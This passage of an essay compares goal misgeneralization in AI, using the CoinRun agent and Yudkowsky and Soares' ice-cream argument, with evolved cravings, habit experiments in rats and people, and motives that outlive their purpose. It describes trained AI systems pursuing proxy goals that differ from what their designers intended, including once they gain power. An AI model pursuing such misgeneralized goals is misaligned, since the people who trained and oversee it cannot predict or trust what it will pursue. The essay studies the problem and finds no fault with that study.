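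Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, uses ice cream to apply the same reasoning to people. In an earlier version of the argument, he said that humans evolved to want foods like strawberries, honey and cooked gazelle, and that ice cream, which came later, combines more sugar, salt and fat than anything in the ancestral environment.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that the last part was false. Prehistoric people had honey and animal fat, and an equal mixture of the two is about 41 percent sugar and 50 percent fat, while ice cream is roughly 20 percent sugar and 10 percent fat. Yudkowsky conceded the point but thought that the analogy still held and was perhaps more meaningful than before. People ended up preferring a food whose appeal depends partly on its being frozen, which matches nothing obvious in the ancestral environment.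 Ice cream also lacks the micronutrients that used to accompany calories, and some versions replace the sugar with a substitute. He thought this outcome would have been almost impossible to predict by simple means.

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares included the correction in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They imagine aliens who study human evolution closely, learn that human taste buds respond to sugar, fat and salt, and predict that future humans will enjoy raw bear fat with honey and salt flakes. That food fits the description better than ice cream does, but supermarkets fill their freezers with ice cream. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people who know how an AI was trained are in the aliens' position. They could know in detail what the training rewarded and still be wrong about what the system would pursue once it had the power to choose.

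One reader tried the aliens' recipe. Signore Galilei's *I ate bear fat, to prove a point* (2025) describes a tasting at Inkhaven, a gathering of bloggers, using rendered rather than raw fat to avoid parasites. About ten people came, and six filled in a survey. All six rated the snack at least 7 out of 10. Two preferred it to ice cream, three preferred ice cream, and one gave both a 10. Both foods averaged 8.5.

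The people surveyed had chosen to come, the snack was a novelty with expensive honey and salt, and they were comparing it with ice cream from memory. One commenter suspected that some of them wanted to prove Yudkowsky wrong. The survey makes it hard to maintain that the aliens' guess was absurd, but it can't show that they were right about what people in general would choose.

Signore Galilei thinks the argument still has some merit, because knowing that people would enjoy a food is not enough to predict what they will produce and eat. Supply explains much of that gap, since bears are dangerous, slow to breed and expensive to feed, whereas people domesticated cattle thousands of years ago. But it can't explain all of it, because lard and beef tallow are cheap and nobody sells much of either with honey and salt. Another commenter suggested that digestion also matters, because cream disperses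 in water, while a bowlful of pure fat would make most people feel sick.

The practical explanation creates a further problem for the argument. Suppose people would prefer bear fat and eat ice cream only because bears are hard to farm. As people became richer and more capable, they would switch to the food the aliens had predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on the opposite pattern, where more power leads to stranger and less predictable choices.

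The dispute is mostly about prediction, but goal misgeneralization does not require that the proxy be hard to predict. Anyone who watched CoinRun's training levels could have guessed that the agent might learn to run to the right. It matters more here whether people who eat ice cream are pursuing a proxy they learned from correct feedback.

### Whether the learning went wrong

In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope accepts most of the facts about ice cream but denies that they show misgeneralization. Ancestors who ate sugar, fat and salt tended to have more children, so selection favored brains with circuits that produce reward in response to such food. When a person today eats ice cream, these circuits produce reward, and the person becomes more inclined to eat ice cream. Reward normally has this effect, so anyone who had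 watched which of the person's actions led to reward would have expected the result.

Pope's objection depends on a distinction between what selection changes and what experience changes. A person's genome sets out how the brain learns and what it finds rewarding, much as training code does for a neural network. The connections between neurons store what the person has learned, as a network's weights do. Selection acts on the genome, which passes on almost nothing that parents learned, so each child has to learn again from their surroundings.

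In CoinRun, the researchers trained one network and then moved the coin. Modern people grow up in the changed environment, so they are more like a new network that learns from scratch in the new levels with the old reward function. If that function rewards sweetness, the network will learn to get sweetness. Lloyd and colleagues' definition of mismatch allows for this, since the organism can develop the harmful trait in the new environment.

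Ice cream then looks like a case of wrongly specified reward, since eating it produces a high reward from taste. In the discussion of his *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Pope explains why the brain's rewards could not simply track fitness. An animal's fitness depends on descendants it may never see, and it would learn almost nothing from a signal that arrives so late and so rarely. Selection instead produced rewards for earlier steps, such as having sex. Programmers call this reward shaping and use it for the same reason.

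Some commenters on Pope's *My objections* answered that he had changed the subject, because Yudkowsky's example concerns selection across generations. Selection could not distinguish "seek the nourishing foods that exist here" from "seek anything with these tastes", since both led to the same meals before people invented ice cream. Another commenter argued that, similarly, even if developers never reward a bad action during training, an AI system could still come across one later, as people came across ice cream.

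Another answer was that language models also learn on two timescales, first through long training and then by adjusting to each prompt as they read it. On this view, a human lifetime might correspond to reading the prompt. This helps the comparison a little, but reading a prompt normally doesn't change the model's weights, while a lifetime of eating keeps changing the connections in a brain. Pope also points out that nobody intervened when human behavior drifted away from fitness. AI developers can watch what a system does and change its training.

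A hypothetical case from the same discussion fits Pope's own standard. A child learns from ice cream that she likes licking cold things, then licks a metal pole in winter. A single learner has carried a lesson from one situation into another where it fails. But when her tongue sticks to the pole, she doesn't need anyone to explain the problem. She expected the pole to be pleasant and it wasn't, so "I was wrong about that" describes the mistake well.

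### Fitness as a measurement

Kaj Sotala, who writes about psychology and AI, attacks the premise that selection had a target at all. His example is a breeder who likes pale moths. The breeder has 100 moths, which between them carry 120 copies of a gene version for pale color and 80 copies of a version for dark color. All 36 of the palest moths breed, along with 36 of the 48 intermediate ones and 8 of the 16 darkest. If each breeding moth contributes 100 copies to the next generation, there will be 5,400 pale copies and 2,600 dark ones. The fitness of each version is the number of new copies divided by the number of old ones:

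$$\text{pale: } \frac{5400}{120} = 45 \qquad\qquad \text{dark: } \frac{2600}{80} = 32.5$$

The breeder wanted pale moths, so it would be odd to say that the breeder was aiming for high fitness. The two fitness values measure how strongly the breeding favored pale moths, and whatever the breeder had selected would have had the higher value. Sotala argues that the same is true when birds do the selecting. In England, dark peppered moths did better once soot had blackened the cities, and pale ones did better again after the air cleared. An observer can describe both changes as selection for fitness, but selection favored different colors at different times.

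Selection doesn't always raise average fitness either. Sotala cites a textbook case in which some bushes evolve trunks and shade their neighbors. The trees spread, but they put so much energy into wood and shade each other so heavily that they produce less fruit than the original bushes did.

Sotala argues that people who have few children today are still weighing the desires that selection gave them, but in new circumstances. These desires include wanting to have sex, have children and look after them, and people weigh them against each other and against other things. Contraception is the usual evidence that people have abandoned what selection favored, but long before it existed, people limited their families by killing or neglecting infants. Foragers, for whom children were a burden, had smaller families than farmers, for whom children were useful workers.

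This is a good answer to anyone who thinks people once tried to maximize their descendants and then stopped, but it is less convincing as evidence that people's goals have stayed the same. Desires that lead to many children on farms and none in some modern cities could fit almost any family size, so family size does little to test the claim. This is a version of the problem from the first section, where several goals could explain the same behavior.

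The comparison can also be made without referring to fitness, by saying that a taste for sweetness spread because it led people to nourishing food, and that sweet food today often nourishes them badly. This version needs only the history of one trait, and the moth example does not count against it. It is also a smaller claim, because the supposed goal here is nourishment, which many people do care about.

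### How well evolved drives fit

The answer depends on whether the "training" is selection over many generations or learning in one life:

| Feature | Selection over generations | Learning in one life |
|---|---|---|
| Correct feedback shaped the behavior | Only loosely. Reproduction affected which genes spread, but nobody intended a goal that this feedback could be correct about. | Doubtful. The brain rewards the sweet taste itself, including the taste of ice cream. |
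| The proxy and the intended goal agreed in training | Largely, for sweetness and nourishment. For status there is little evidence. | Usually not. A child in a rich country meets sweets and soft drinks from the start. |
| The skill survives the shift | Yes. People use all their abilities to get what they crave. | Yes, for the same reason. |
| The behavior is flexible pursuit | Yes in people, who will cross town for ice cream. Hardly at all in the beetles. | Yes. |
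| The holder breaks no standard of their own | Yes, as far as fitness goes, since it was never their standard. | Sometimes. A dieter who eats the ice cream breaks one, and a contented eater does not. |

The more a creature's behavior looks like the pursuit of a goal, the more of it comes from learning after birth, and the weaker the comparison with selection becomes. A beetle probably does not need to learn how to find a mate, so selection shaped its behavior fairly directly and Pope's objection has little force. But its behavior on the bottle looks like a fixed response to a cue rather than the pursuit of a goal. People pursue sweet things much more flexibly, but each person learned how to do so in the modern environment, from rewards that ice cream really does supply.

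A more basic difficulty is that evolved drives have no designer. Langosco and colleagues wanted their agent to get the coin, but nobody wanted the first humans to spread their genes, and the humans had no such aim themselves. Evolved drives resemble goal misgeneralization in that a preference can outlast the circumstances that favored it, but there was no original goal for them to depart from.

### What a person with a craving can say

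If the comparison were perfect, people would always have had misgeneralized goals, but they would not necessarily have had a concept of them. A man who wants something sweet can say so, and if someone asks why, he may say that he is tired or has always had a sweet tooth. Böhm and Pfister's chains of explanation tend to end at such states and dispositions. To say "My taste for sugar evolved because it helped my ancestors reproduce, but it no longer serves that purpose," he has to know about natural selection, what early humans ate and what sweetness used to indicate. People had sweet tooths for many thousands of years before anyone knew these things.

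Learning the biology behind a desire doesn't usually change it. The guests at the bear-fat tasting were unusually well informed on this subject, since they had come to test an argument about evolution. One of them commented "yum" and gave the snack 10 out of 10.

Tastes do change. A reader of Signore Galilei's account described eating huge amounts of sweets, feeling terrible and then losing the desire for them. Frosting had come to taste like being tired and unwell. This is one person's recollection, but it is believable, and the bad experience changed the taste. The same reader thought the evolutionary explanation of sugar cravings had little practical use.

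The everyday terms "junk food" and "empty calories" come closer than "craving" to expressing the central idea of a proxy that has separated from its purpose. Both describe something that appeals to the appetite for food without doing what food is for. People apply them to their own meals, and need to know only a little about nutrition, and nothing about evolution, to do so. But someone who says "this is junk" is criticizing the snack and has not yet said that their own liking for it is a poor guide. The terms also apply only to eating, as "people-pleaser" applies only to approval.

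The words "temptation" and "giving in" describe the person, but somebody who ate sweets all day and saw nothing wrong with it would not think to use them. Addiction, where the wanting can continue after the pleasure has gone, raises different issues and comes up later.

One might reply that evolutionary explanation is now part of everyday speech. Spector (2015), in *The evolutionary reason humans crave sugar*, tells general readers that "we can blame our sweet tooth on our primate ancestors", and quotes the evolutionary biologist Daniel Lieberman, who calls sugar "a deep, deep ancient craving". Many people who have never studied biology now say that their "caveman brain" made them finish the cookies. Folk psychology changes, and we have no good reason to exclude an idea from it because scientists thought of it first.

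This reply is partly right. The popular story resembles goal misgeneralization in that a desire that was a good guide in one setting became a bad one in another, though the person who has it did nothing wrong. Someone who knows the story can describe this mismatch in themselves, which the word "craving" alone would not convey.

The way people use the evolutionary story limits its usefulness. It covers the whole species, so it explains why nearly everyone likes sugar but not what a particular person learned from their own rewards. People who "blame" evolution are often making an excuse, which gives them no reason to look further. There is also little evidence about early social life, so someone can invent an ancestral reason for almost any habit. Such stories can't help identify which habits really are proxies.

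A person could still apply the pattern to their own life. A woman who always finishes her plate might say that the habit made sense in a house where food was short but doesn't now that restaurants serve her twice what she needs. That would be a fairly good everyday description of a learned proxy. But she would first have to suspect the habit, and the story about cavemen and sugar gives her no reason to suspect it more than anything else she learned as a child.

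## Habit experiments in animals and people

Most people would call always finishing one's plate a habit. People also say "it's just a habit" to admit that they keep doing something after the reason for it has gone. Habit is a possible everyday equivalent of goal misgeneralization, and it avoids one difficulty with evolved drives, because a person forms a habit within their own lifetime, from what they did and what they gained by doing it.

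Psychologists use the word "habit" more narrowly than most people do, to mean a response that a familiar context triggers regardless of the current value of its outcome. They test for habits by outcome devaluation, in which they make a reward unwanted and see whether the trained action continues.

### Stored values and planning

Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016), in *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, describe habit and planning as two ways of using experience of reward. The habit system follows the "law of effect" of the psychologist Edward Thorndike, by which an action that leads to reward becomes more likely. Its modern version is *model-free* learning. The learner stores a number for each action in each situation, roughly the average reward that the action has brought there. In a simple version, a learner that takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and receives reward $r$ adjusts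 the stored number like this:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r - Q(s,a)\,]$$

Here $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how far one experience moves the number. To choose an action, the learner looks up the numbers and favors the higher ones.

The planning system is *model-based*. It learns what each action leads to, keeps track of what each outcome is worth, and combines the two only when it has to choose:

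$$V(s,a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid s,a)\,u(o)$$

$P(o \mid s,a)$ is the probability that the action produces outcome $o$, and $u(o)$ is what that outcome is worth now.

Suppose a rat that presses a lever for food learns, away from the lever, that the food makes it ill. The value $u(\text{food})$ falls, so the planned value of pressing falls too, even though the rat has not touched the lever since. The stored value $Q$ stays the same, because it changes only when the rat presses the lever and experiences the result. Looking up a stored value is faster and takes less computation than planning, but planning adapts at once. According to one proposal, planning controls behavior early in learning, while the stored values are still unreliable, and habit takes over as they become more accurate.

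### Rats and poisoned food

In the early 1980s, the psychologists Adams and Dickinson used this difference to investigate why rats press a lever. Adams taught hungry rats to press a lever for food. He stopped training some once they had learned the task reasonably well and trained others for much longer. Then, with no lever present, he paired the food with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, so that the rats learned to dislike the food. Finally, he put them back at the lever and delivered no food.

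Withholding the food matters because, if pressing had still produced it, the rats could have learned from new experience that pressing led to something nasty. Even a purely model-free learner would then have stopped pressing.

After the food lost its value, the moderately trained rats held back from pressing the lever, while the extensively trained rats kept pressing. Smith and Graybiel (2014) explain in *Investigating habits* that the moderately trained rats must have had that particular food in mind, since they adjusted when its value changed. Researchers came to define a habit as behavior that persists after its reward is devalued.

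Long training does not always have this effect, and sometimes it isn't necessary. Smith and Graybiel note that rats form habits with less practice if food becomes available after varying lengths of time, so that any single press has little to do with getting it. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* (Eder and Dignath, 2019) describes a classic study in which rats extensively practiced two actions, each for a different food. After the researchers paired one food with a toxin, the rats worked less for that food in particular. Rats in such studies often still made some effort to get the devalued food, which some researchers took as a sign of habit. Eder and Dignath point out that a rat might simply be checking whether the food is still missing, and that the devaluation was usually incomplete.

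### Stale popcorn

Researchers have used milder ways of spoiling a reward for people. In *The Pull of the Past*, Neal, Wood and colleagues (2011) gave a box of popcorn to each of 98 people who had come to see a film at a campus cinema. Some of the popcorn was an hour old and some was a week old. The participants thought the study was about personality and taste in films. They watched 15 minutes of trailers, and the researchers weighed the boxes before and after. The participants then rated the popcorn and reported how often they ate popcorn at the movies, which was the study's measure of habit.

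In a cinema study by Neal and colleagues, people with strong popcorn habits ate about 63 percent of their box whether the popcorn was fresh or stale, though they liked the stale popcorn no better than anyone else did. People with weak habits ate much less when it was stale. Another 60 people watched music videos in a nearby meeting room, where even those with strong popcorn habits ate less when the popcorn was stale. In a second cinema study, some people ate with their non-dominant hand, and this also led habitual eaters to eat less when the popcorn was stale.

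The claim that habitual eaters ate "equal amounts" of stale and fresh popcorn slightly overstates the results. In the cinema, staleness reduced the percentage eaten by an estimated 30 points for people with weak habits, 20 for those with moderate habits and 10 for those with strong habits. The last effect was not statistically significant, but that doesn't establish that staleness made no difference. The study also relied on people's existing habits, and frequent popcorn eaters may differ from other people in other ways. The meeting-room results do rule out the simplest alternative explanation, that frequent popcorn eaters will eat anything.

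### Failed attempts to create habits in the laboratory

Researchers have to decide who repeats an action and how often if they want to show that repetition itself produces a habit. Tricomi and colleagues did this in 2009 with 31 people, who learned to press keys for two snacks when they saw certain abstract images. One group trained for a day and the other for three days. Each person then ate one of the snacks until they were tired of it. When the images appeared again, the one-day group pressed less for that snack, while the three-day group kept pressing for it, much like Adams's overtrained rats.

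de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, tried five times between 2011 and 2016 to produce a similar effect and failed each time. In one experiment, 74 students learned to press a foot pedal within 750 milliseconds of a warning on the screen to avoid an unpleasant shock to the wrist. Half of them practiced twice with each warning and the rest 33 times. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes from one wrist and told the students that no more shocks would come to it. A student acting from habit should still have pressed the pedal for that wrist, but extra practice did not make this more likely. The other four experiments used a loud noise instead of the shock, a different laboratory task in which one reward loses its value, and two versions of Tricomi's task.

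Two later teams also failed to reproduce Tricomi's result. Most people in both their groups kept pressing for a snack they had just eaten their fill of. The teams suggested that one day of the task was enough to create a habit, so the extra days had no further effect.

*The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) offers a simpler explanation: many of these people still wanted the snack. They didn't have to eat it on the spot and could take it home for later. Some may also have pressed because they were bored or thought that earning more would count as doing well.

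Vázquez-Millán and colleagues therefore replaced the snacks with pictures of gold bars and diamonds, both worth money. After one or three days of training, a message told participants that gold would now reduce their earnings. Of the 107 participants, 71 clearly adjusted their key presses. The proportion was higher after three days (40 of 52) than after one (31 of 55), the opposite of what the theory of habit predicts. People who still rated the devalued reward as fairly pleasant tended to change their behavior less, and the researchers found the same pattern when they reanalyzed the two earlier teams' data. The correlations were modest (0.20 to 0.32), so weak devaluation probably accounts for only part of the persistence. The method of sorting participants was also crude. Some had hardly pressed for anything beforehand, so the method classed them as insensitive to the outcome even though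 they had never pressed for the devalued reward.

Eder and Dignath describe an experiment that fits this explanation. People learned which symbols and keys went with red and yellow lemonade, and seeing a lemonade's symbol made them press its key more. The researchers then made one lemonade taste bad. When participants had to drink what they earned right after each round, that lemonade's symbol no longer made them press its key more. When they could take the bottles with them, the effect disappeared at first but came back in the next round.

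Vázquez-Millán and colleagues report better evidence of habits in people from experiments that allow little time to respond. In one, people practiced matching a response to each of four images, for either one session or four days. They then had to switch two of the responses. Those who had practiced longer made more of the old responses by mistake, but only when they had to answer very quickly. With more time, people can usually override a habit. This may be why habits appeared in the cinema, where people were busy watching the trailers, and mostly did not appear when people sat at a screen with nothing else to do. It explains the shock experiment less fully, because that experiment did set a short time limit. Thirty-three pedal presses may be too little practice compared with years of eating popcorn at the movies.

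The snack experiments also give a reason to interpret persistence carefully. Someone who keeps working for a thing that seems to have lost its value may be acting from habit, or the behavior may be goal-directed, toward a goal the observer has not thought of.

### Changing the value and moving the coin

Devaluation and the CoinRun experiment change different terms in the planning equation. Devaluation lowers $u(o)$, the value of the outcome, without changing $P(o \mid s,a)$, the probability that an action leads to it. The rat still has good reason to believe that pressing the lever brings food. Moving the coin changes $P(o \mid s,a)$, because running to the right no longer reliably leads to the coin, which is still worth 10 points.

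A third animal test is more like moving the coin. Smith and Graybiel describe a plus-shaped maze in which a rat starts from the south arm and must turn right, into the east arm, to find food. After training, the researchers start it from the north arm. A rat that has learned where the food is turns left and reaches it. A rat that has learned only to turn right ends up in the empty west arm, and researchers count this as the habitual strategy.

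The plus maze leaves one question open. A rat that goes to the east arm from both directions could be after the food, or it could simply be heading for the east arm. To tell these apart, one would have to put the food somewhere else, where the rat could see it. The following table sets out what each kind of learner should do:

| Change after training | Learned a fixed response | Learned to reach a place | Wants the food itself |
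|---|---|---|---|
| The food becomes worthless | Continues | Continues | Stops |
| The rat starts from the other side | Turns into the empty arm | Reaches the usual place | Reaches the food |
| The food moves, in plain view | Makes the usual turn | Goes to the usual place | Goes to the food |

The CoinRun agent behaves like a rat that has learned to reach a place. It can navigate a new layout, where a fixed response would fail, but it ignores a reward that has moved.

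A devaluation test would not have revealed this. If the researchers had made the coins worthless during testing, the agent would still have run to the right, because its training was over and nothing on the screen showed what a coin was worth. For the same reason, an agent that had learned to chase coins wherever they were would have kept collecting them. Both agents would count as habitual under the test, although only one had learned the wrong goal.

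A fixed habit would not get a player far in CoinRun. A player who had learned one level by rote, as a series of timed runs and jumps, would soon jump too early and run into an enemy in a newly generated level, where the obstacles are in different places. The misgeneralizing agent gets across new levels because it adjusts each move to what is in front of it.

Real habits are less rigid than that. *Habits in Dual Process Models* (Wood, Labrecque and colleagues) points out that similar cues can trigger the same habit. For example, someone who always adds sugar to their coffee after cream may do so even with an unfamiliar cup. A player with enough habits of this kind, such as jumping whenever an enemy comes close, might well cross a new level. Even so, "habit" would be a name for each of the player's responses, not for their combined effect of taking the player to the right.

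Model-free learning need not produce rigid behavior, so calling it habit can mislead. Gershman and colleagues treat model-free control as habit, but their description fits a learner that keeps a table of separate values for familiar situations. The CoinRun agent learned in a model-free way, since it had no model of the game to plan ahead with, yet it is a neural network that works out its next move from the image on the screen. It can therefore respond sensibly to arrangements of obstacles it has never encountered.

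### Whether people think in terms of habit

Research on how people understand one another has mostly assumed that people explain behavior by beliefs, desires and plans. Gershman and colleagues tested whether people also explain it by habit. They showed 264 adults a map on which someone traveled between work and home, always by the shortest route available. Some participants saw two trips and others saw eight. Then a new shortcut opened, and the participants predicted which way the traveler would go.

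Of those who had seen two trips, 94 percent expected the traveler to take the shortcut, as did 86 percent of those who had seen eight. Real people may be less alert to shortcuts. Gershman and colleagues cite virtual-maze research in which, after nine trips, most participants missed half of the shortcuts that became available.

The participants then learned that the traveler had kept to the old route, and wrote down why they thought this had happened. Habit came up in 43 percent of the explanations after two trips and 57 percent after eight. The count is generous because it includes any answer with a word such as "usual", "normal" or "familiar". Still, many people who had not expected a habit thought of it once they had something odd to explain.

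In two follow-up studies, people were told about a commuter called Bob and estimated how likely he was to miss the shortcut after commuting for between 5 and 100 days. When the instructions mentioned habit, their estimates rose with the number of days but leveled off at around 50 percent. When the instructions didn't mention habit, the number of days made almost no difference.

People applied the concept much more readily to a small physical action. In the next experiments, a man starting a new job hears that his office door will jam if he turns the knob counterclockwise. Participants predicted what he would do on a scale from 0 (definitely counterclockwise) to 100 (definitely clockwise). The average was 83 if his doorknobs at home turned clockwise and 41 if they turned counterclockwise, so in the second case people leaned slightly towards expecting the mistake despite the warning. Some participants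 read that he had jammed the door and trapped a colleague inside for the day. When his knobs at home turned counterclockwise, 32 of 41 people chose "he was used to turning the door knobs this way" as the explanation.

They also took account of the conditions under which habits take over. With the misleading knobs at home, the average prediction was 33 if the man was in a hurry and 64 if he hesitated first. People also expected more mistakes when he had a lot on his mind than when he was concentrating.

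People treated habit as a partial excuse. On a scale from 0 to 100, blame for trapping the colleague averaged 48 when the man's knobs at home explained the mistake and 69 when they should have helped him avoid it. In the experiment on distraction, people blamed him less if he had been preoccupied (39) than if he had been concentrating (49). Being in a hurry made no difference to how much they blamed him.

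Ordinary people therefore have a fairly accurate concept of habit, but they seem to use it too rarely. Gershman and colleagues are cautious about this because they did not measure how often real commuters or office workers act from habit. They suggest that planning may be easier to notice because it takes conscious attention, and people can also mistake a habitual response for something they wanted to do. Habit was easy to diagnose in the doorknob stories because readers were told what the man had learned at home, but that history is usually unavailable for a learned proxy.

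### How well habit fits

Of the candidates so far, habit has the best account of how the behavior began:

| Feature | Does habit have it? |
|---|---|
| Correct feedback shaped the behavior | Usually. Pressing the lever really did produce food that the rat wanted. |
| The proxy and the intended goal agreed in training | Yes. The response and the useful result went together, which is how the habit formed. |
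| The skill survives the shift | Only in part. The action stays fluent while the cues are present, but it may be the wrong action, as in the plus maze. |
| The behavior is flexible pursuit | No. A cue triggers a particular response. |
| The holder breaks no standard of their own | Often. Someone who slips means no harm, though a person who has resolved to give up a habit does break a standard. |

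The best argument for habit is that it persists after the circumstances that made it useful have changed, and can do so even in someone who knows about the change. A misunderstanding usually ends once the person learns that circumstances are different.

Habits differ from misgeneralized goals mainly in being less flexible. In *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior*, Wood et al. (2021) write that a habit brings one specific response to mind, while people can reach a goal by different means. For example, a hungry person who wants comfort might choose pizza, fried chicken or pie. Their example of a habit is a professor who walks to his usual entrance although he knows it is closed for renovation. When he reaches the barrier, he notices his mistake and goes to another door.

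Some psychologists reject this contrast. They hold that goals drive all human action, and that the professor still had the goal of using the old entrance. If they are right, habits are much closer to goal misgeneralization. Wood et al. reply that no experiment could refute this view, because someone can always propose another goal that the experiment didn't rule out.

The professor's behavior at the barrier is more informative than the general argument. If his goal had been to use the old entrance, he might have looked for a gap in the fence or come back after the builders had left. He went to another door instead, so the goal that took over was his original one of getting into the building. The CoinRun agent, by contrast, got past obstacles and continued to the right.

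The same check would help with the employee who agrees that careful answers matter more than fast ones but still works to empty the inbox. This person would probably blame force of habit. That would be right if they start typing quick replies whenever they sit down at their desk, but not elsewhere. If they instead write templates, pass difficult messages to colleagues and answer email from the beach, habit is the wrong explanation, because they are finding new ways to empty the inbox.

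A wrong diagnosis would also suggest the wrong remedy. Neal and colleagues note that people who move to a new home, away from the old cues, seem freer to act on their goals. New surroundings would do little for an employee who was really pursuing an empty inbox, because the employee would take that aim to the next job, where fast replies might matter even less.

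## Means that turn into ends

An employee who keeps finding new ways to empty the inbox is behaving too flexibly for it to be a habit. Colleagues would be more likely to say that the employee had misplaced priorities, or had lost sight of what the email was for. People use these phrases when somebody keeps pursuing something with energy and skill after it has stopped serving its purpose.

### The love of money

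In *Utilitarianism* (1863), the philosopher John Stuart Mill used money to explain how a means becomes an end. People at first want money only for what it buys, and in itself it is no more desirable than "any heap of glittering pebbles". But because money regularly helps satisfy their other desires, they come to associate it with that satisfaction and want it for its own sake. The desire to own money can then become stronger than the desire to spend it, and can keep growing while the desires for what it buys fade.

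When a means turns into an end, the person's experience resembles a history of correct feedback that fits two goals. For someone who grows up poor, every coin saved brings food or safety nearer, so "get money" and "get what I need" call for the same actions. Once the person is rich, the two goals call for different actions.

Mill argued that once somebody wants money for itself, it has become part of that person's happiness, as music or health can be. He did not think this was necessarily a mistake, and he thought life would be poor if people could not learn to enjoy what they first wanted only as a means. His main example was virtue, which people may first practise to gain pleasure or avoid pain and then come to love for itself through the same kind of learning. He objected to the love of money only when it did more harm than good to the general happiness.

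The philosopher G. E. Moore ridiculed part of this in the "Hedonism" chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903). Mill had defined happiness as pleasure and the absence of pain, and Moore pointed out that coins are neither. He accused Mill of breaking down the distinction between means and ends, and of confusing what people desire with what is desirable. Anyone who calls a miser's priorities misplaced needs the distinction between desired and desirable, because the miser's present desires can't show that they are wrong. The standard for judging the goal learned in CoinRun is what the designers intended, but for a miser the standard has to come from other people or from what he used to want.

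Mill also distinguished wanting money for itself from habit, in which people keep doing what they no longer desire. A retired trader who still checks share prices every morning without caring about them is acting from habit, whereas a miser wants the money and is unhappy when he fails to get more.

### Motives that outlive their reasons

The psychologist Gordon Allport turned such cases into a general theory. In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937), he proposed that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but stop depending on them. A man who first went to sea to earn a living becomes a wealthy banker and still longs for the sea. A good workman can't bring himself to do a sloppy job, even when careful work costs him money. A student takes a course because it meets at a convenient hour and stays with the subject for life.

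Allport was arguing against psychologists who traced every adult interest back to a few instincts. Many of his human examples are imagined, so they show that the pattern is familiar but not how common it is. Some of his experimental evidence comes from rats. In one study, Olson put collodion, a liquid that dries to a film, on rats' ears, which made them scratch and clean themselves. He repeated the treatment four days later. A month after the start, a microscope showed no trace of irritation, but the rats were still cleaning themselves a great deal. In another study, rats that had learned a long, difficult path kept using it for a while after they had learned an easy one.

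The rats kept scratching, but nothing shows that they had acquired a new goal. To show that, researchers would have to prevent the scratching and see whether the rats found another way to clean their ears. The workman is a better example because he can apply his standards to a job he has never done.

The psychologist William McDougall had raised a good objection to an earlier version of the theory. If means turn into motives, the skills people practice most should become their strongest motives, yet adults rarely walk or get dressed for the sake of it. Allport replied that only unfinished skills become motives. A child learning to walk does it for its own sake, while an adult walks to get somewhere. Lasting interests such as science or a craft persist because nobody ever completes them. By this reasoning, fortunes and inboxes can easily become ends, since a fortune could always be larger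 and an inbox always fills up again. The theory does not carry over easily to trained systems, because the CoinRun agent kept running to the right after its training had finished and its skill had stopped improving.

### Officials and their rules

In *Social Theory and Social Structure*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1957) described a similar change inside organizations, which he called the displacement of goals. He argued that a bureaucracy needs officials who follow rules reliably, so it encourages more devotion to the rules than the work strictly requires, much as an engineer builds a bridge to carry more than the expected load. The officials then become devoted to the rules themselves instead of their purpose, so that "an instrumental value becomes a terminal value". They cope badly with cases that the rule-makers did not foresee.

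Merton's example is Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian who piloted Admiral Byrd's flight over the South Pole. Balchen declared in 1927 that he intended to become an American citizen, which required five years of continuous residence in the United States. The Department of Labor held that he had broken his residence by going to Antarctica, although he had traveled on an American-flagged ship, as part of an American expedition, to an area the United States had some claim to.

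The ruling doesn't show that anyone had forgotten the purpose of the residence rule, absurd as it looks. The naturalization bureau explained that treating the expedition's base as American soil would have meant deciding an international question outside its authority. An official who regretted the result could have made the same decision. Merton notes that pensions, regular raises and promotion by seniority encourage officials to conform. Someone who applies a foolish rule to protect a pension still treats the rule as a means, but to a different end. Merton thought self-interest was only part of the explanation, because officials also take pride in their way of working. We can't tell from the Balchen case which of these motives were at work.

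Merton also discusses "trained incapacity", a term from the economist Thorstein Veblen that comes closer to goal misgeneralization. It describes people whose training worked well in the past but leads them to do the wrong thing in new conditions, which they don't recognize as significantly different. The training misleads them because it was sound. The term thus covers correct feedback, a distribution shift and good faith.

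"Trained incapacity" fits goal misgeneralization less well in other respects. In an illustration Merton repeats, chickens learn that a bell means food, and the bell is later used to gather them for slaughter. The chickens are responding to a cue rather than clearly pursuing a goal. "Incapacity" also suggests a skill that no longer works, whereas the CoinRun agent still crossed its levels very well. And people rarely use the term in everyday speech. A clerk is more likely to say "I'm set in my ways", which describes a habit.

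### Numbers that replace values

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses the term "value capture" for cases in which a simplified metric replaces a richer value and distorts it. For example, someone who cares about health may end up caring about a step count instead. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth agrees that such cases go wrong but points out that simple measures help people make decisions when the real value is too complicated to measure. He therefore asks when maximizing a proxy does harm.

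He starts from a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) in which a situation gets better as any of $n$ features increases, but a proxy includes only $k < n$ of them. Providing each feature uses limited resources, and each has a lowest possible level. As the proxy approaches its maximum, every omitted feature falls to its lowest level, because if one were still higher, reducing it would free resources to improve a feature that the proxy includes.

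In Neth's example, the two features are happiness, $x$, and beauty, $y$. The true value is $x + y$, neither feature can go below zero, and the limit on resources is

$$2^x + 2^y \le 20$$

The best attainable point has $x = y \approx 3.32$, for a total of about 6.64. Someone who counts only happiness ends up at $x \approx 4.25$ and $y = 0$, a total of about 4.25. That is a loss for a person who started with 3 of each, whose total was 6, but a slight gain for a person who started with 2 of each, whose total was 4. Whether pursuing an incomplete measure does harm therefore depends partly on the starting point and on how far the neglected features can fall.

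The model describes what happens in the world but doesn't cover what a person has come to want. A researcher may publish many trivial papers because her department counts publications, while wishing she could write one good one. Her colleague may publish just as many because he now cares only about the count. The outcome is the same, but only the colleague's values have changed.

### A proposed common mechanism

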